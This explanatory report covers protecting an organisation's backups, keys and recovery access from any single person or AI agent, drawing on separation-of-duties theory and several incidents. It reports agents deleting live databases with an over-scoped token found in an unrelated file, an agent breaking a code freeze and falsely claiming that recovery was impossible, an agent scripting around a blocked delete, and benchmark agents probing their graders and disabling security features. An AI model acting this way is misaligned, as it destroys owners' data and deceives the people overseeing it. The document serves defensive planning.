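# Protecting an organisation's last line of recovery from any single person or automated agent

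## What is a last line of recovery, and what makes a boundary around it hard?

An organisation's last line of recovery is the set of copies, keys and access without which it could not restore its critical data and services. Most organisations find out what theirs consists of in an emergency, such as when a storage system fails, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment) spreads through the network, or somebody deletes the wrong database. Administrators prepare for such events by keeping several copies of anything important, but the copies help only if they survive the event that destroys the live system. That is harder to assume now that organisations let AI software change live systems, because such software can send a second destructive command before anyone has read the first.

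### How a command reaches the infrastructure

An agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools with little or no human intervention. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies lists an agent's usual parts: a language model, external tools and data sources, memory, a planning workflow, and privileges to act on other systems. The model only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into a request and attaches a credential, such as a secret key or token, which proves to the receiving system whose request it is.

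For infrastructure, the receiving system is the control plane, meaning the interfaces people and programs use to create, change and delete infrastructure, as distinct from the data it holds. The control plane checks that the credential is valid and that its owner has permission, then carries out the request. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud databases, shows how little a request needs to contain. The caller names the database and says whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, and can decline both in one command. The deletion may take some time to finish, but the customer has no further decision to make before the data is lost. AWS tells customers who regret a deletion to contact its support team at once, since recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

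The check applies to a principal, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations. A principal can be a person, a program, an agent, or the cloud provider's own staff and automation. The check does not depend on motive. A tired engineer, an agent that has misread its task and a thief with a copied key all send the same request and get the same result. In spring 2026 an agent at the software company PocketOS needed only nine seconds to delete the company's live database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that the backups were beyond recovery too, because any credential that opened the database also opened them. The database and its backups were in the same failure domain, which is everything that one fault, credential or command can damage.

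### Which copies a deletion takes with it

People use the word "backup" for several different things. One is a replica, a second live copy that software keeps in step with the first, often within seconds. A replica protects a service against the loss of a machine or a building, but it doesn't protect records that somebody deletes by mistake, because the software copies the deletion too. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, describes replication as a classic but flawed answer to the question of whether a team has a backup, because an errant deletion probably reaches every synchronised copy before anyone can isolate the problem.

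A snapshot captures the state of a database or disk at one moment and does not include later changes, so records deleted today are still in yesterday's snapshot. Google defines a backup as a copy that a team can load back into a working application. It calls a copy that can't be loaded back this way an archive, which is useful to auditors but of little help in a disaster.

An offline copy is one that live systems cannot reach for most of its life. *Offline backups in an online world*, written by James L for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2019, sets two conditions: connect the backup to live systems only when necessary, and never have every backup connected at once. Cloud storage cannot be physically unplugged, so access rules have to isolate it. The storage refuses connections while idle, the machines that make backups hold no valid credentials between runs, and a machine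 that does connect may add new copies but may not overwrite old ones. The popular 3-2-1 rule (three copies, on two devices, one of them off-site) requires none of this, so an organisation can follow it with all three copies online. The NCSC had seen ransomware encrypt connected drives and cloud storage along with the originals.

What else a deletion destroys also depends on what the actor deletes. Deleting records inside a database and deleting the whole database through the control plane have nearly opposite effects on a replica.

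| Copy | Someone deletes records inside the database | Someone deletes the whole database on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Loses the same records | Survives in the same region, where AWS turns it into a standalone database |
| Manual snapshot | Still holds them, if it predates the deletion | Survives |
| Automated backup | Still holds them, until AWS's retention period for the backup runs out | Disappears from the same region unless the caller chose to keep it; a copy in another region survives |
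| Offline copy | Still holds them, if it predates the deletion | Survives |

The right-hand column covers only a single command, so it looks more reassuring than it should. Manual snapshots and retained backups last only until somebody deletes them with another call to the same control plane, and a promoted replica is an ordinary database that a further call can remove. A principal with permission for all of these calls could make them in perhaps a few more seconds. Of the four, only the offline copy can't be deleted this way, and only while it stays disconnected.

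### How far back, and how long

A recovery point is the past moment to which a backup can return a system, and recovery time is how long the return takes. Organisations set a target for each. *RPO*, in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. *Recovery Time Objective*, from the storage industry association SNIA, defines the recovery time target as the longest acceptable time for restoring applications and their data to a correct working state.

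Suppose an online shop regularly exports its database to a file, and the newest file holds the data as of 13:20. At 14:00 an agent deletes the database. The recovery point is 13:20, so the shop loses forty minutes of orders. If loading the file takes three hours, the shop reopens at 17:00. If the owners had set targets of at most one hour of lost data and two hours of closure, they would have met the first but missed the second.

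In a similar example from Google, a transaction takes seconds to replicate, an export of the database may take 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying filesystem may take hours. Restoring that backup would probably take as long as making it. But an export written to the same filesystem as the database shares that filesystem's flaws. Copies that have less in common with the live system therefore tend to be older and slower to restore, and an organisation falls back on them last.

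A recent copy can also be useless if it was made after the damage began. When Google studied 19 of its own data recovery efforts, the most common losses that users noticed came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug. A team that keeps only three days of snapshots would have no copy from before the damage. Recovery also needs to be fast. Google describes an email provider that told users their mail was permanently lost, then announced several days later that it could recover it. By then, furious users had moved elsewhere.

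### What a restore needs besides data

An intact encrypted backup is useless without its key, so anyone who destroys the only key has in effect destroyed the backup. The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends encrypted offline backups. *New guidance on ransomware-resistant backups*, a summary of NCSC advice for businesses in Northern Ireland, counts key management as part of protecting the data. CISA suggests that in some cloud environments the account that creates and manages keys should have no permission to use them, and the account that uses keys should have no permission to create or manage them, though it acknowledges that the extra administration does not suit everyone.

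Somebody must also be able to sign in to the account that holds the backups. If the incident has destroyed the administrators' accounts or the servers that ran the sign-in system, the copies may be intact in an account that nobody can open. CISA advises organisations to consider a second cloud vendor for their backups in case an incident affects every account with the first.

An organisation also needs systems to restore its data to. Many organisations describe their servers and networks in files, a practice called infrastructure as code, so that software can rebuild them on demand. CISA recommends keeping offline copies of those files, along with images of critical systems, the source code or installers, and the licence agreements. It also recommends keeping spare hardware, and notes that some system images will not install correctly on different machines.

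The least tangible part of a last line of recovery is knowing how to restore. CISA asks for a hard copy of the incident response plan, because nobody can read a plan stored on a dead network. Engineers also have to understand how the restored data fits together. Google describes applications that keep large files and their index in separate stores with separate backups, so a restore may leave old files beside a current index, or the reverse. Google therefore has its teams practise restores against set targets instead of practising backups. An actor who can destroy the keys, the accounts or the rebuild files may be able to prevent recovery without touching the data.

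### Why an instruction is not a limit

The simplest precaution is to write "never delete production" into an agent's standing instructions. The model receives this as text, along with the task, the files the agent has read and the output of its tools. The instruction probably makes a deletion less likely, but it doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) explains that an instruction in a prompt cannot serve as a limit because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing a competing instruction in a web page or log entry that the agent reads. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, which can happen without an attacker. They also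 give an example in which a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, as its permissions allow, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

Jarmak summarises the point as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where blast radius means whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision. Jarmak acknowledges in the monograph that the evidence for containment practices is thin, consisting of incident reports and accounts from single organisations, with no controlled comparison. This particular claim hardly needs one, because whether a given credential can delete a given backup depends on configuration, which an administrator can test on a disposable copy.

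An organisation's last line of recovery needs a hard boundary around it, which is a limit enforced by a system outside the actor's authority. The limit therefore holds whatever the actor decides and whatever anyone tells it. A lecture on agent permissions at UT Austin makes a similar distinction between what an agent can touch, which the operating system enforces, and when it must stop and ask a person. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, likewise explains that the program around the model enforces the permission rules, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do.

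Moving the rule out of the model helps, but the rule still has to cover every route to what it protects. The University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that the agent can reach their files through its built-in file tools or the command line, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Credentials raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule inside the agent's program governs only the requests that pass through that program, and the agent's key also works from a script running somewhere else.

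AWS's database service has an example of each kind of gap. Its web console requires a person to type "delete me" before deleting a database. The command line and the programming interface don't, so an agent that uses them never sees the prompt. AWS also offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion through every interface and that the console turns on by default for new databases. This is much better and should stop most mistakes. But any principal with permission to modify the database, including a thief or an agent determined to finish its task, can turn the setting off with one extra call, without an outage, and then delete the database.

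Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 with a user named O'Hara and a file X. To find out whether O'Hara can get at the file, one must check O'Hara's present access, whether O'Hara may change the file's access settings, whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. Jarmak gives a modern version, in which an agent that cannot delete a snapshot might still take on a backup administrator's role, edit an identity policy, obtain a stored administrator's token, or get an unrestricted helper service to delete it. Jarmak concludes that the authority to remove snapshots or change backup policy belongs in a separate administrative domain that the agent cannot reach through its normal route to extra permissions. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* go further and suggest that a service block every request to delete or alter an existing backup.

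### Two keys

Separate administration is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial paper offered eight design principles drawn from experience, because nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws. The principle of fail-safe defaults has a system refuse access unless a rule permits it. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The principle of separation of privilege bears most directly on recovery, and Saltzer and Schroeder credit the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973.

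They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust and more flexible than one that needs a single key. Once the lock is shut, its owners can keep the keys in different places and make different programs, organisations or people responsible for them. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and the rule that two people must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) includes a photograph of the double-padlocked safe that held the launch codes for Titan II missiles.

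Smith lists separation of privilege among the five principles that still thrive, often under names such as separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Smith considers complete mediation obsolete, because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products now share the decisions and none has enough information to decide alone. That seems right for network traffic but less so for backups. A request to delete a stored copy has to pass through the service that stores it, whichever interface the request came from, so that service can check every such request.

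Saltzer and Schroeder recommended separation of privilege only "where feasible" and thought their principles worked best as warnings that a design violating one deserves a careful second look. The benefit of separation also depends on keeping the keys under separate control, because an administrator who can issue both can open the lock alone.

### The single-actor test

An organisation can apply this principle to recovery with the single-actor test. It fails the test if any one principal, using all the access it can reach, could destroy every usable means of recovery.

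The question deliberately leaves out motive, because a principal's access sets the same limit on the damage from accident, manipulation or malice. In an accident, an engineer or an agent names the wrong database. In manipulation, a forged email deceives the engineer, or a planted instruction deceives the agent. Malice covers the resentful insider and the thief with a stolen token. These three causes correspond closely to the 1975 categories of accident, deception and breach of trust, and they call for different training and different kinds of monitoring.

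Suppose a firm keeps its database on AWS with a replica, nightly snapshots, and automated backups that AWS also copies to a second region. Everything is in one account, and one administrator has full control of it, so the firm fails the test despite having copies in two regions. If the firm adds an offline copy in a separate account under a second person, but encrypts it with a key held in the first account, it still fails. The administrator cannot access the new copy but can make it unreadable by destroying the key.

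Once the firm also moves the key to the second account, the administrator can ruin everything in the first account but not the offline copy, and the second person can ruin the offline copy but not the live database or its snapshots. The firm then has to check whether anyone or anything else with access could ruin every copy of the data alone, including an agent that can reset both people's passwords and the staff of the cloud provider that hosts both accounts.

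## How have agents destroyed data together with its backups?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, while the data was still missing. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published its own account within days. The two accounts agree on almost every step of the deletion and differ mainly about the backups.

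### How a token for domain names deleted a database

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes before customers see them. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it deleted a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, to fix the mismatch.

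The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched the machine and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and according to Crane, nobody there knew it could do anything else. But it had the widest scope Railway offers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes it as an account-scoped token, which works on everything in the account, across every workspace its owner belongs to.

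The agent then sent a single web request containing the token, the operation name volumeDelete and a volume identifier. Railway's control plane accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for a release script. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds. Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the programming interface deleted it without a delay or a confirmation step.

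Crane asked the agent why it had picked a production volume while working in staging, and published the answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion because the model generated it afterwards, in reply to an angry question.

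The answer also quoted a standing rule that the agent had supposedly broken, which forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Read strictly, that rule doesn't cover a web request to a hosting company. PocketOS also had its own safety rules in the project. Crane concludes that rules written into prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the token system and the provider's interface.

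Crane also complained that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. That goes too far, because Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But these scopes only restrict where a token works, so a token for managing production domains could presumably still have deleted production volumes. Of the types Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside apps acting on a user's behalf has finer permissions. Crane's request for tokens limited by operation therefore seems fair.

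### Where PocketOS's backups stood

Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored the newest copy it could get, which was three months old, and reopened without the records made since then. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the database, though the payment processor was still billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover anything.

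Abdelwahab describes two sets of backups. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway separately keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. The agent's request went through an old part of the interface that performed a cascading delete, which also removed the items attached to the volume. Abdelwahab writes that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the message and reports that the restoration was apparently complete. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the engineers used, but it was most likely the off-site backups, since they are the only ones in the post that were separate from the customer's volume.

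Both accounts can be true. Crane was describing the backups that a customer could see and restore, and Abdelwahab was including copies that only Railway's staff could reach. Jarmak's statement that the backups could not be recovered likewise holds only for what PocketOS could do by itself. PocketOS could hardly have planned around copies it didn't know existed, and it didn't learn until the third day whether its recovery point would be three months old or close to the deletion.

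Railway has since given its programming interface the same 48-hour soft delete as the dashboard, so a deletion hides the data at once but erases it only after the delay. It now delays the deletion of backups too, and has promised to make the scope of each token clearer when a customer creates one. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough, though it would help less if nobody noticed a loss over a weekend. Abdelwahab also writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, because it offers only a fixed set of operations. That is a vendor's assurance, and whether it holds depends on what those operations can delete.

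### A swapped file at DataTalks.Club

The agent at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. At DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning, the agent had its access with the owner's full knowledge, and the trouble came from a file. Founder Alexey Grigorev wrote a post-mortem, published by alexeyondata as *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and later went through the events again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

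Grigorev managed the course platform on AWS with Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it has built. Its "plan" command compares the descriptions with this list and works out what to change, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes everything on the list. Running "destroy" can therefore delete three test servers or all of a business's infrastructure, depending on which state file is in the folder.

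On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. Claude Code recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site, but Grigorev put it into the course platform's project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file, which lists the resources Terraform has already built, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, creating about a hundred resources when Grigorev expected five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it started applying the plan before Grigorev worked out what was wrong. Grigorev stopped it partway, which left some duplicate resources on AWS.

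Grigorev then asked the agent to remove the duplicates, told it to leave production alone, and asked to see the list first. The agent began deleting them through AWS's command line. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive containing the real state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one, so the state file there now described the live course platform. When deleting the duplicates one by one became awkward, the agent proposed running `terraform destroy` as the cleaner option. This would have been quite sensible before the swap. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and let the command run, and at about 11 p.m. the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers were gone.

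Grigorev was not especially worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. The AWS console still listed the latest backup's creation event, but the backup was gone. AWS support later confirmed that the request was to delete everything. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had not known that AWS deletes automated backups along with the database by default.

Grigorev had to upgrade his AWS support plan to get help, which added about 10% to his bill. Support answered in 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. While he waited, he had to consider that the older courses might be lost for good. The snapshot was restored 24 hours after the deletion, following a phone call and an internal escalation. The data covered two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

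Grigorev accepts the blame and says Claude was not at fault, but also says that nobody doing the job by hand would have unpacked a production state file into the folder and then run destroy. That second claim is hard to check, but it has some basis, because Grigorev was watching and agreed to the command without knowing what it now referred to.

Afterwards Grigorev set up a nightly export of the database to storage that Terraform does not manage, turned on deletion protection, and moved the state file off the laptop. Every night a script also builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. Grigorev now runs all Terraform commands by hand. These changes would very probably have saved the data in February. But everything is still in one AWS account, and according to the post-mortem, someone could switch off deletion protection from the command line. An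 administrator's credential might therefore be enough to destroy every copy. Grigorev told Rootly that a team should use separate accounts, but that for one person the extra work isn't worth it.

### A false report that recovery was impossible

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform where agents build software from users' descriptions, deleted the live database of an app belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent could reach it directly during development because Replit did not yet automatically separate development and production databases. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands against the live data. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, this happened during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change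 nothing, and the agent reportedly also produced fake data and invented test results.

The backups survived, although the agent told SaaStr's Jason Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. SaaStr describes the episode as an attempt at concealment. Fortune (2025) reports Lemkin's more cautious view that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed. This explanation requires no motive and seems at least as likely as concealment, because language models readily give confident answers about systems they haven't checked.

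Either way, somebody who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there, or overwritten it while starting again. Agents do sometimes report damage accurately. In November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while correcting page numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude told Baude which files it had deleted and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, which he could. But after an incident, the person in charge can tell whether the agent's report is accurate only by trying the restore.

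Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune reports that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's current documentation, *Data recovery*, describes different recovery methods for the two databases. Customers can restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

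### A television season and a disputed culprit

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), which summarises the story, the sources claimed that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material, and that the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery, destroying many hundreds of days' work.

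The broadcaster, TV4, changed its explanation during the day, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about any AI. Programme director Mia Lindqvist then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own, that most production companies use AI in their work, and that the main problem was a failed backup at the production company, Mastiff. At around three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, still gave human error as the cause.

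The evidence is weak on both sides. Aftonbladet's sources are unnamed, and TV4 commissioned the show and has kept the details of its investigation private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points out. Lindqvist's earlier wording also allowed for the possibility that a person made a mistake while using an AI tool, which the later statement appears to rule out. TV4's finding deserves more weight because it is the only one from a named source, but outsiders cannot check it.

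The culprit's identity doesn't matter much for recovery. In both versions, somebody or something with access to the server deleted the edit, and there was no working backup to restore it from. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

### What the four losses had in common

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Replit and SaaStr | *The Challenge Sverige* |
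|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 | February 2026 | July 2025 | Reported October 2026 |
| Actor | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, with the owner's agreement | Replit's agent | A person, according to TV4; an AI agent, according to unnamed sources |
| Credential | Account-wide token found in an unrelated file | The owner's own access to AWS | Direct access to production during development | Access to Mastiff's server; no further details public |
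| Command | One volumeDelete request | terraform destroy, with the wrong state file | Destructive database commands | Not public |
| Location of backups | Attached to the deleted volume, with further copies off-site at Railway | In AWS, tied to the deleted database | In Replit's own version history | Not public; the backup failed |
| What limited the damage | Railway recovered the data by the third day | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours | The rollback worked, despite the agent's claim | Raw footage survived, so editors could start again |

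At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the provider had tied the backups to what they protected, so a single command from the agent deleted the database and every copy the customer could see. This is worse than giving an administrator permission to delete both, because the administrator would have to send a second command and might reconsider before sending it. The link is also easy to miss in advance, since the backups appear on screen as separate items until they are deleted.

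Backups can similarly share a disk with the originals. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair some analysis software and to work only on copies. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed git's store of earlier versions on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of the files by name but could no longer recover their contents. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it warrants some caution, but the mechanism is ordinary. A second copy on another machine would have protected against it.

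Synchronised storage copies a deletion, as a replica does. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's desktop agent tidy a family computer and approved its request to delete temporary files. The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack* reports that the agent then deleted a folder with 15 years of photographs. The agent used the command line, which bypasses the recycle bin. iCloud had already synchronised the change, and the computer had no separate backup. Davidov recovered the photographs after Apple's support staff told him about a feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

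Railway, AWS and Apple each held a copy that the agent's command had not erased, and in each case the owner learned of it only after the loss. These owners were fortunate, but relying on such copies is a poor plan because the customer doesn't set the terms on which they exist, may wait days for them, and depends on the same provider that could itself cause the loss. Grigorev's nightly export is a better model in this respect, because the owner knows where it is and has tested it.

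In these cases, the agents also had more access than their tasks required. An agent doesn't need permission to delete a disk to change a domain name, or access to the live database to remove duplicates. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which an agent, blocked from running a particular delete command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Grigorev's conclusion that an agent doing development work should have no way to reach production.

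### Why none of this gives a rate

These incidents don't show how often agents destroy data together with its backups, or whether they do it more often than people. They became public because somebody lost something valuable and wrote about it, and almost nobody writes about the thousands of sessions in which an agent moved some files without incident. People delete production databases too, and an engineer who does so may have good reasons to keep quiet. The Swedish case raises another problem, because newspapers may now be quicker to report a loss when the story involves an AI agent, whether or not the agent caused it. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same jobs with the same permissions, and none of these cases comes close to that.

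*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded uneventful runs as well as alarming ones. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair jobs, such as restoring a degraded storage system or removing a dead server from a database cluster. The agents worked on test machines with full administrator rights and no human supervision. Each combination attempted each job three times, and 515 of the 648 attempts left usable logs. A language model reviewed actions from those logs for seven kinds of danger, including destructive file operations, network disruption and unsafe restarts.

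The logs contain 16,511 commands, and the researchers kept 27 flags, spread over 16 trials. In 22 of these, the agent was exploring the evaluation system, for example by looking for the tests that would grade it. In two more, it switched off a security feature across a whole cluster to get past one obstacle. The remaining three were destructive file operations. The examples that Gao and colleagues give come from jobs on Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its records on several machines. When the job was to repair a network fault or reconcile copies that disagreed, agents deleted live copies or wiped a machine so that it would rejoin the cluster. The cluster may look healthy after such a repair even if the original data did not survive.

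Gao and colleagues say that their counts are not a calibrated risk rate, so three trials in 515, about 0.6%, is not an estimate of the chance that an agent destroys something. They kept the positive findings but no complete record of negative ones, so an unflagged command may never have had a proper review. The reviewing model can also miss or misjudge things. Some combinations had logs for all 36 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a log for only one. Claude Code with the model Fable 5 had complete logs and no flags, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers warn against treating the absence of a flag as evidence of safety. The count also ignores severity, so wiping a test machine counts the same as wiping a company's data. The 12 jobs did not include the kind of managed cloud services on which PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost their data.

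Another part of the study is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on an agent after a loss. In one job, the agents had to recover records from a damaged SQLite database. The information they needed was in its write-ahead log, a file where a database stores changes before merging them into the main file. Opening the database in the normal way can trigger that merge and discard the pages needed for the repair. In 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt failed this way. Opening a database involves no delete command, so a filter that looks for dangerous commands would probably miss the mistake. Gao and colleagues advise preserving the evidence before running any diagnostic tool that might change it.

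## How does separation of duties stop a single actor?

The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could each complete a destructive task, from the first request to the last deletion, without needing anyone else's access. Accountants have long tried to prevent this kind of control over money. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the usual example of purchase orders. An employee who both creates and approves orders can invent one, approve it and pocket the money. If one employee must create the order and another must approve it, the fraud needs at least two people, which raises the chance of discovery.

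American federal agencies work under a rule of this kind, published in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Under this rule, which applies to computers as well as cash, managers should consider dividing responsibilities so that one individual doesn't control every critical stage of a process. GAO suggests, for example, separating the people who process transactions from those who manage the databases.

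In accounting, separation of duties works partly by deterrence, because a clerk who needs an accomplice may decide that the risk is too great. Deterrence does not work on an agent that has misread its task, and it probably has little effect on a thief in another country. But separation can still stop both, because neither can use a permission it cannot get.

### From the accounts office to the computer

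In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial computer security and made separation of duties one of the two main mechanisms of their integrity model. The other was the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent with one another. In response to their paper, organisers held a three-day meeting in Massachusetts that October, which is recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

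Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties, because consistent records can still be false. A computer can check that an invoice matches an order, but it normally cannot check whether the goods are in the warehouse. They proposed that different people order the goods, check the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment, so that a false entry by one of them would probably conflict with what another had seen.

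Clark and Wilson left most of the enforcement to a security administrator, who had to work out by hand which users could run which programs. The person who certified a program was not supposed to run it, but Simon and Zurko point out that the model did not include the certifier's identity, so the administrator had to remember it. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that two conspirators could not count on working together.

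### A definition that a program can check

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, turned the principle into a condition on permissions. Suppose that a task needs the permissions p1, p2, …, pn, and that the organisation wants at least k people to take part, where k is greater than 1 and no greater than n. The system is safe if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. If P(u) stands for the permissions of user u, the following must be true for every choice of k − 1 users:

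P(u1) ∪ P(u2) ∪ … ∪ P(uk−1) ⊉ {p1, p2, …, pn}

When k is 2, this means that no single user holds the whole set.

Their example uses Clark and Wilson's purchasing task, with one permission each for ordering, checking the invoice, checking the goods and paying. The company wants the whole task to require at least three people, and ordering and paying to require at least two. Alice can check goods and pay, Bob can order and check invoices, and Carl can only order. Nobody can both order and pay, so the second rule holds. But Alice and Bob together have all four permissions, so the company fails its three-person rule even though each person's access looks reasonable.

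Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles, such as "finance" or "warehouse", and then assign people to those roles. A natural way to enforce separation is therefore to make some roles mutually exclusive, meaning that no one person may hold them together. In the purchasing example, the company could forbid anyone to hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, so that checking the goods, checking the invoice and paying would take three different people. It would also have to keep finance staff out of engineering and quality, the two roles that can place orders.

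Li and colleagues distinguish the aim (the task requires at least k people) from the mechanism (certain roles exclude each other). If one role has all four permissions, no rule about combining roles can help, because a person with that role can complete the task alone. A sound set of exclusions can also become inadequate if somebody later adds a permission to a role for an unrelated reason. The system would still enforce the exclusions and report no violation, but one person might now be able to complete the task.

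### Fixed permissions or a memory of who did what

The separation described so far is static, meaning that it depends only on who holds which permissions. In dynamic separation, the system also records who did what and uses that record to decide what to allow. For example, a clerk may be allowed to create and approve orders, but not to approve an order they created.

Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in two roles. They describe several looser versions, including one that stops a user from acting twice on the same object and another that lets people hold several roles as long as those roles don't together cover a complete business task. Their own version, history-based separation, combines these two, so a user may perform every kind of step but never all of them on the same item. Nash and Poland's study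 of a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions supports the criticism of rigidity. They found that the product enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. According to Simon and Zurko, the product had two groups of authorising officers, and each transaction needed one officer of the day from each group.

A weaker rule, also often called dynamic separation, only prevents a user from having two roles active at the same time. Li and colleagues show that this does not enforce separation of duties, because a user can sign in with the first role, do half of the task, sign out, then sign in with the second role and finish. An agent could do this in seconds without breaking the rule.

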